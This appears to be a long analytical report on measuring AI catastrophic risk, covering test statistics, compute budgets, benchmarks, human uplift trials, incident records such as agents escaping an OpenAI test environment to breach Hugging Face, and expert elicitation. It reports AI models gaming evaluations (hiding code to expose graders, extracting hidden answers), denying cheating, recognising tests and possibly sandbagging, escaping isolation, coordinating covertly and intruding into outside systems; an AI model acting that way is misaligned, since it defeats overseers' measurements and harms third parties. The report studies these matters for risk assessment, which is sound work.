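A model that succeeds in 2 of 10 runs may have a true success rate above or below 20%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, is about 3% to 56%. The lower end is the rate at which two or more successes in 10 runs would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would.

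The calculation is simplest when there are no successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.31, so a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 31%.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
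| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The disagreement over GPT-5.5 therefore matters little, since 2 and 3 successes in 10 lead to almost the same conclusion. Even the rise from 3 to 6 between the Mythos Preview checkpoints is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is stronger evidence because no model had completed that range before.

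Anterola and colleagues give a success rate of "< 0.05" for the models that never finished the range. The data do not support a limit that low. The researchers count 15 failed runs for Claude Opus 4.5, but AISI stopped most of these at 10 million tokens and gave only five the full budget. AISI has never seen a model finish with a budget below 30 million tokens, so only the five long runs provide much evidence about whether Opus 4.5 could finish, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 52%.

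Testers would need 72 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 5%. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.5 at about $85, so 72 runs would cost about $6,100, plus the time to review them. According to its list of publications, AISI has also released a tool that spends more runs on tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops early on the others. More runs would narrow the estimate only for this one simulated network, and real networks differ from one another.

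The success rate of a single run also understates what a persistent attacker could do. If each run has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 89%. This matters most where an attacker loses little by failing and nobody notices the failed attempt.

### How the computing budget moves the score

Testers limit tokens, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI, the limits made little difference until recently, because many models soon got stuck and gained nothing from a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this has changed for hacking tasks. A tester who had stopped every run on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview.

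The effect is just as clear in AISI's time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For the best models AISI had tested by July 2026, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Long tasks explain most of this gap. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also makes progress look slower. Among models from the past year, the time horizon rose about 60% more steeply with the larger token budget than with the smaller one.

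Larger budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets above typical levels, average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, although the gain varied widely between models. The gain was 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark whose usual budget is already large, and close to zero on the medical benchmark.

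McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, and results at small budgets show what is possible with few resources. For cyberattacks, however, even the large budgets are cheap. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens costs about $2 at the price it gives for Opus 4.5. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over several years, but most criminals would be willing to spend more than $2. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is should therefore look at the results for the larger budget.

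### Tests that wear out or break

Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind the nine cyber risk models, is now saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it. The top score rose from about 55% in October 2025 to about 93% by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, who excluded Cybench from their own risk model for this reason. The experts' estimates of how risk rises with the score may still be right, but the score can't rise much further.

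AISI has the same problem with its own suite of shorter hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI therefore knows that the model's time horizon is long, but not how long. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

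New, harder tasks solve the problem of saturation but make old and new scores difficult to compare. The research non-profit METR, which measures time horizons for software tasks, changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5 then rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

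Scores on the same benchmark can also differ widely. Anterola and colleagues give a top score of about 20% on the full set of CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. They also cite a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI obtained on part of the set with its own testing software. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who saw only the benchmark's name could draw opposite conclusions from them.

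Some tests are faulty. AISI once ran a hacking task that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. In an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test), AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found cases where the model refused the task or had trouble with its tools. A tester who looked only at the score could mistake any of these for a lack of ability. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 80 of the other 90, it scores 80% even though it solved 89% of the solvable tasks.

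### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, and METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

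METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the tester discards the four tasks on which it cheated. Because time horizons depend heavily on the few longest tasks, a change of this size in the success rate can change the estimated horizon by a large factor.

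None of the three rules is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success overestimates the model's skill at software engineering, because real projects rarely come with a hidden answer to extract. Discarding the cases avoids both judgements, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

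How to interpret cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. An AI system that finds an unintended way into protected files has not done the programming task, but it has shown a skill relevant to cyberattacks. The cheating is therefore evidence for a cyber risk assessment, but it does not show up in a single score.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on scores that OpenAI supplied and assumes that the trend continued. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

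*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks that how developers train a model matters more. In the impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems.

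Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has staff read transcripts before it publishes results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts is a reasonable precaution, but it becomes harder as runs grow to tens of millions of tokens.

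### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was running in. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test system to see what it could find out. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

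A model that recognises a capability test may deliberately perform below its ability so that testers judge it less dangerous than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In a behaviour test, the danger is that a model acts well only because it has recognised the test. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so signs of recognition alone do not show that a result is wrong.

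METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems, such as a model that systematically sought power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

The argument is awkward for regulators because both bad behaviour and its absence can count as warning signs. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether a model has improved or only become better at evading monitoring. METR says that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the difference. Useful evidence would include how the developer trained the model and whether it penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide them.

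### Trials with people

The gap between what a model knows and what a person can do with its help is especially large in biology. AISI gave sets of written questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that frontier models now score far higher than these experts in biology, but that such knowledge is far from enough to match the support an experienced researcher gives in a laboratory.

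A randomised trial tests the practical work directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, so any large difference in results is likely to come from the AI rather than the volunteers' prior skill.

In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. On the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices complete the work as a whole.

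These percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differed by one success. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so the result is compatible with AI reducing success by four-fifths or nearly tripling it. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 320 people in each group.

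A null result of this size is still useful because it makes a tenfold increase in the success rate very unlikely for those models and volunteers. Some people might have predicted such an increase from the models' scores on written questions.

Hong and colleagues also analysed individual tasks, where there were more successes. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial (it was "post-hoc"), so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint and is better suited to suggesting what the next trial should test.

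Small gains on separate tasks could matter if they multiply. In a chain of three tasks, a 1.4-fold gain on each would make success on the whole chain 2.7 times as likely. Using the ends of the interval instead, success would be 0.4 times or 18 times as likely. A risk model that used the trial's estimate for each step would therefore have to include anything from a substantial reduction in risk to a very large increase.

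Even a larger trial with the same result would not establish the risk in late 2026, because the AI models have changed. In AISI's cyber range, the average number of steps rose from 11 to 22 between models released in November 2025 and April 2026. Progress in hacking may not carry over to laboratory work, but it shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Users also change as they learn what to ask an AI model and when to distrust its answer.

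The choice of volunteers and tasks further limits what the result can show. Someone with some scientific training might gain more from AI than a novice, because they could spot its mistakes, or less, because they already know much of what it tells them. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous agent, so they have to use safer tasks, and someone must judge how closely those resemble the real ones.

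No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since developers release new models every few months and a trial takes longer than that to plan, run and analyse. A standing programme that repeated the same tasks with each generation of models would be more useful than occasional large trials, because it would show whether uplift is rising.

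Trials with novices may become less important for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can do much of the work itself, while a chatbot gives advice that a person has to carry out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that some people without technical skills may still find an agent hard to install, but chatbots can help them do it. As installation gets easier, a novice with an agent should succeed about as often as the agent alone, which AISI's range already measures. This doesn't apply to biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

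### From a test result to a risk estimate

AISI says Mythos Preview's success shows that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directs it to and has already obtained access. A risk estimate also needs evidence about attacks where these conditions don't hold. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and it is adding active defenders to future tests, which RAND also recommends.

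As a trusted tester, AISI can have developers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the model can do. Members of the public would still face those filters. Test conditions are closer to real use for an open model such as GLM-5.2, because users can remove the safeguards.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the missing factors can matter. Suppose a model completes 60% of attacks on an undefended network, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in, and defenders fail to stop 20% of the attacks that get in. Each attempt then has a 0.6% chance of success, so 100 attempts a year would produce an average of 0.6 successes, and 10,000 would produce 60. If defenders failed to stop 80% of the attacks that get in, both averages would be four times as high.

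In this example, the range measured only the 60% success rate. The interval for 6 successes in 10 runs goes from 26% to 88%, a factor of about 3.4. The effectiveness of defences and the number of attempts could each be uncertain by a larger factor, so better information about defenders and attackers would improve the risk estimate more than further runs on the same range.

A model's failure on a good test can be more informative than its success. If a model cannot carry out an attack even with a large budget, good tools and no defenders, it is unlikely to do so under harder conditions, whatever it or its user intends. METR used this kind of reasoning when it focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. For current models, it considers limited capability a more important safeguard against catastrophic loss of control than the models' intentions, but it expects intentions to matter more as models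 improve. Once a model passes the test, regulators need evidence about its behaviour, the people who can use it and the defences an attack would face.

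## Incidents and near misses as evidence

Records of real events can supply some of the evidence that tests leave out, because those events involve live networks, actual users and deployed defences. But nobody controls how many incidents occur, and the public hears of only some of them. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such records for decades.

### How other industries learn from near misses

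In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the signs at first but closed off the leak before it damaged the reactor. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread the signs for much longer, and part of the core melted.

The Lewis group, which had criticised the Reactor Safety Study's uncertainty estimates, also recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyse events like the one at Davis-Besse. The Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if the resulting chance of core damage is at least one in a million.

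Suppose a group of reactors records five precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each of which left a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The five chances add up to 0.005, which gives an estimated rate of one core-damage accident in 200,000 reactor-years. A regulator who counted only accidents would find none, and could rule out only rates above about one in 330 reactor-years. The precursor estimate is much more informative, but it depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which analysts get from a model of the plant.

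American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents independently of the airlines and the regulator.

An AI regulator would need the same four things: a definition that leads different people to count the same events, a duty to report them, a count of exposure (the equivalent of reactor-years or flight hours) and investigators who do not depend on the developer. Some laws now require reporting, and mandatory incident reporting is among the leading proposals in the US Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No public count of exposure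 exists, and outside investigators have mostly needed the developer's permission.

### An espionage campaign with a commercial model

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

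The case is good evidence that attackers can delegate most of a real espionage campaign to an AI model. But Anthropic established the facts from its own records, and outsiders could not check its estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign about two months after noticing it in mid-September. One detected campaign is also little evidence of how often such campaigns happen, because nobody knows how many developers have missed. The attackers wanted information, so the case gives only indirect evidence about attacks meant to destroy things or kill people.

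### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face's investigation, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests.

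Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve because of faults in the test.

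The incident shows that agents can escape isolation, organise themselves on a large scale and attack an outside company when nobody has told them to, but not how often this happens. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Although this is the developer's own claim, it is a reason not to apply a failure rate from these tests directly to ordinary use.

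The investigators disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face's team believed that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test was scored. This matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have removed the second motive. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

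METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information and comment on the text, and METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. The extra time helped, since they learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

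This arrangement still has considerable limits. METR did not examine earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the rest was so extensive that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its decisions about the text were influenced by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. An accident board with legal powers would not have to consider future invitations when writing its report.

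The intrusion was disclosed quickly, but the technical findings came more slowly. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days after it ended, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings followed on August 26, about six weeks after the attack.

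There were warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI describes agents that communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. As at Davis-Besse, nobody acted in time on a less serious event that preceded a more serious one of the same type.

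### Incidents at other developers and later disclosures

Other companies besides OpenAI have had the same failure. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* also names Google. Anthropic did not announce until late July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as far back as April, according to the news agency Anadolu.

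These developers train and test their models separately, so similar failures at several of them point to a shared cause in current methods. The companies supplied most of the facts, and they had removed safeguards in some of the tests. The cases are therefore much better evidence that the problem is common to the industry than evidence about which company's models are safer.

OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and another four in October. It rated two of those four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

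California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has tested these claims. KPBS reports that OpenAI told NPR the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. That objection to the lawsuit may be fair, but the underlying risk looks larger if every major developer has the same problem.

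The Australian Medicare portal case could involve harm to people outside the technology industry, because Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. California appears to be referring at least partly to this case when it alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also cites Australian government websites. If the allegations are correct, agents in a test can reach systems that hold private medical data. The introduction to the complaint does not include how many records were involved or how long OpenAI took to report the access, and it does not allege that any patient's treatment suffered.

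An episode on September 20 is a better example of a near miss in which a safeguard partly worked. According to California's account, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. A nuclear analyst would record the detection as a success and the shutdown as a failure, and update the estimates for both. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

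### What counts as one incident

The published totals differ widely because they count different things.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intrusion into Hugging Face, as a single event | – |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in that intrusion | METR |
| 27 | Loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had made public by November 16, according to California | IBTimes UK |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, according to California | California Attorney General |
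| More than 100 | Incidents of this kind across the major developers | Financiarul, citing Fortune |
| Hundreds | Company and government systems breached by agents of four developers | Harvard Gazette |

These totals may all be correct, but they count different things. The 700 agents are participants, the 27 public incidents are events, and the figure of 80 includes cases in which no attack succeeded.

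Databases do not yet solve this problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events as AI incidents or hazards. It has at least three entries on the July attack: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The third also covers cases at Meta and Anthropic. The AI-generated summaries are also inconsistent. According to the first, no customer data was stolen, but the second mentions data exfiltration. A researcher who counted entries would count this one attack at least three times, and might miss other incidents that have no entry.

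The classification of an incident can also change as investigators learn more. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues its task by means its developer did not intend. A database of misaligned behaviour might have missed the incident at first, and a database of security breaches might have missed it later.

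### Ten incidents in how many runs?

Suppose a developer reports ten incidents in a year. The rate is 1 in 1,000 if its agents completed 10,000 runs that year, but 1 in a billion if they completed ten billion. Over another million runs, the developer should expect about 1,000 incidents at the first rate and probably none at the second.

A year with ten incidents is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year, so chance makes the estimated incident rate per run uncertain by a factor of about four. Not knowing the number of runs makes it uncertain by a factor of a million. A regulator therefore gains more by asking for the number of runs than by reducing the uncertainty from chance, and developers should find that number easy to supply.

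Outsiders have only hints of how many training exercises companies run. According to Financiarul, companies run tens of thousands at the same time. In the July tests, 700 of "tens of thousands" of agents became attackers, which is between 0.8% and 3.5% if the phrase means 20,000 to 90,000. This percentage is not a failure rate in the usual sense, because the agents influenced one another through a shared message board. Their 700 decisions to join were therefore not independent, and another batch of the same size might produce no attackers or several thousand.

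A run is also an imperfect unit because an agent that works for three days has more opportunities to do damage than one that answers a single question. Hours of activity may be a better measure. Regulators would need separate totals for tests without safeguards and for public use.

Incident rates and totals can move in opposite directions. If incidents rise from 10 to 20 while runs rise from 10,000 to 50,000, the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, but the public faces twice as many incidents. The trend in the rate shows whether agents are becoming more reliable, but judging whether society is becoming safer requires the trend in the total.

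Selective disclosure also makes the numerator uncertain. If California's figures are right and use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of its incidents. The undisclosed ones may be less serious, because victims tend to notice the worst attacks, or more serious, because a company has most to lose from publishing serious incidents. OpenAI has announced plans for a framework for disclosing misalignment (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). This should make its reports more consistent, but if OpenAI writes the definition of an incident, it also decides which ones to leave out.

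More reports can mean that a company is searching harder for incidents. OpenAI's disclosures in September and October came after an embarrassing failure, and some of the incidents were months old. A developer that never searched its records would report nothing and look safer. The Decoder reports that METR has therefore asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results.

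### Whether AI made the difference

In the laboratory cases, developers have transcripts that show what their agents did. When people misuse a model, investigators also have to work out whether the model helped them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes several violent incidents and foiled plots in which the planners used AI, but finds limited evidence that AI improved the outcome. It also cites a study by Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI gave terrorists a capability they would have struggled to get elsewhere.

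More recent interviews suggest the opposite. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* presents accounts that 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram gave to a researcher. They said that the group had used major AI models since 2023 to plan operations and make its weapons more lethal. Their accounts are good evidence that the group used AI and found it valuable, but cannot show how many more people it killed as a result, because former members do not know how the same attacks would have gone without AI.

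Official statistics are unlikely to settle the question soon. Europol's figures for 2024, also cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, include 11 bombings. At that level, chance alone would typically change the total by about three from one year to the next, so a 30% increase caused by AI could look like normal variation.

AI's effect on attacks is hard to measure from incident records for the same reason that the cyber risk models are hard to check. As more attackers use AI, fewer attacks without it remain for comparison. Suppose there were 100 attacks a year before AI and there are 120 now, 90 of which involve it. AI is involved in 75% of attacks, but the total has risen by only 20%, and part of that rise could have another cause, such as a new conflict. If AI had become a routine tool, like a search engine, its presence in an attack would be weak evidence of its effect. Regulators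 therefore need to record how attacks are carried out now, while some attackers still work without AI.

Attribution is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic could trace the espionage campaign because the attackers used its servers, and OpenAI had records of its own agents. When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer may have no log of it, and users can remove labels that mark content as AI-generated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that this complicates enforcement as well as attribution after an incident. The known cases are therefore likely to overrepresent models whose developers can see how people use them.

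### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, planners assume that a project has already failed and work out the most plausible reasons. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center applied this method to a first major terrorist attack with AI assistance. They count an attack as major if it exceeds the threshold in frontier AI laws (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained the work to the Harvard Gazette.

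Casper expects that such an attack would involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards, since a developer that combines all the available protections can make a closed model fairly hard to misuse. The researchers treat biological, chemical and cyber attacks as the main routes because developers and government institutes already concentrate on these.

Casper believes an attack will happen eventually, and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". "Eventually" is compatible with almost any level of annual risk. If the chance were a constant 5% each year, an attack would be 92% likely within 50 years but only about 10% likely within two. The pre-mortem is more useful for identifying what to watch than for estimating when an attack will happen.

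One of its arguments leads to a forecast that others can check. Casper says open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open model might match the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. AISI's tests roughly fit this pattern, as GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from seven months earlier. Even with wider access, not everyone might be able to use such a model. Casper says removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that running and modifying the largest models still takes substantial computing power and skill. If that remains true, the danger comes first from well-funded groups.

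An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges developers to give conventional attacks about as much attention as biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported in November that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings. The chatbots produced these plans in a test and nobody carried them out, but the result makes it harder to dismiss conventional attacks as a minor concern.

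This disagreement has legal consequences. If a person used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would exceed the pre-mortem's threshold but would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because a conventional bomb is not among the weapons the law lists.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, there might be no first catastrophe to anticipate. AI could make hundreds of attacks slightly worse, and the total harm could pass 50 deaths or a billion dollars without any single attack doing so. The pre-mortem suits this outcome poorly because it starts from one large attack.

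A regulator can still use it to decide what evidence to collect in advance. If the likely cause is an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, investigators will want to know which versions were in circulation and what they could do. These facts are much easier to record before an attack than to reconstruct afterwards.

### "Nothing catastrophic has happened yet"

None of the incidents described here is known to have reached the legal threshold for casualties or damage. Sceptics can reasonably say that small incidents are not evidence of large ones, and that the Hugging Face attack resulted in access to only five datasets.

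A precursor is by definition an event that stopped short of disaster, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the event was harmless. It is also possible that the event could not have led to anything worse. Nuclear analysts use a model of the plant to determine which is true, but nobody has a reliable equivalent for AI incidents. Jackson and colleagues note that a Bayesian network could use incidents as evidence, but someone first has to estimate how likely each type of incident would be in a dangerous world and in a safe one.

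The number of incidents alone leaves a very wide range of possible risk. Suppose there have been 80 independent incidents, each with the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, and none did. With 95% confidence, this rules out only chances above about 3.7% per incident. The record is therefore compatible with a chance of 0.1% and with a chance of one in a million. If another 80 incidents happened next year, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 8% in the first case and less than 0.01% in the second.

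Investigators could narrow the range by asking the same questions about every serious incident: which safeguards failed, which one stopped the agent, and whether that safeguard would have worked if the target had been a hospital. An agent that stopped only because its test ended is much more worrying than one that a safeguard stopped. METR found that in July, activity wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated.

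## What experts estimate, and how their estimates are collected

Incident records are consistent with a very wide range of risk levels. Regulators who need a narrower range have to ask experts, whose answers depend heavily on how they are asked.

### Four ways to ask

A one-off survey is the cheapest method. Researchers choose a population, such as everyone who published at a major AI conference, send the same questions to all or some of them, and summarise the replies. Respondents don't see each other's answers, so they can't adjust their own to match the majority, but nobody corrects them if they misread a question.

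Surveys are most likely to mislead because the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited and 100 of them are very worried about catastrophe. If 30% of the very worried researchers reply and 7% of the others do, the very worried make up 30 of the 93 replies, or 32%, although they are only 10% of those invited. The response rate in this example, about 9%, is normal for surveys of AI researchers.

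A Delphi study asks experts the same questions over several rounds, typically two or three. The experts answer anonymously and give reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons exposes misunderstandings. But answers can also converge because people drift towards the middle, so how much weight agreement in the last round deserves depends on the reasons behind it.

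In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for many questions with exact deadlines and rules for deciding the outcome. They exchange arguments, update their forecasts and are scored once the outcome is known. Organisers often recruit superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so tournaments sometimes reward participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but it rewards knowledge of other forecasters' opinions rather than of the risk. The two are easy to confuse, and a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an error over a question framed this way. The institute corrected the error in its report.

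The fourth method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, weights experts by their performance. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. It has five steps:

1. The organisers choose test questions whose true answers they know or will soon learn.
2. For each one, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The organisers count where the true values fall. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it.
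4. They calculate how likely a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would be for a perfectly calibrated expert. They multiply this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and usually give no weight to experts with very poor calibration.
5. They use these weights to average the experts' answers to the real question.

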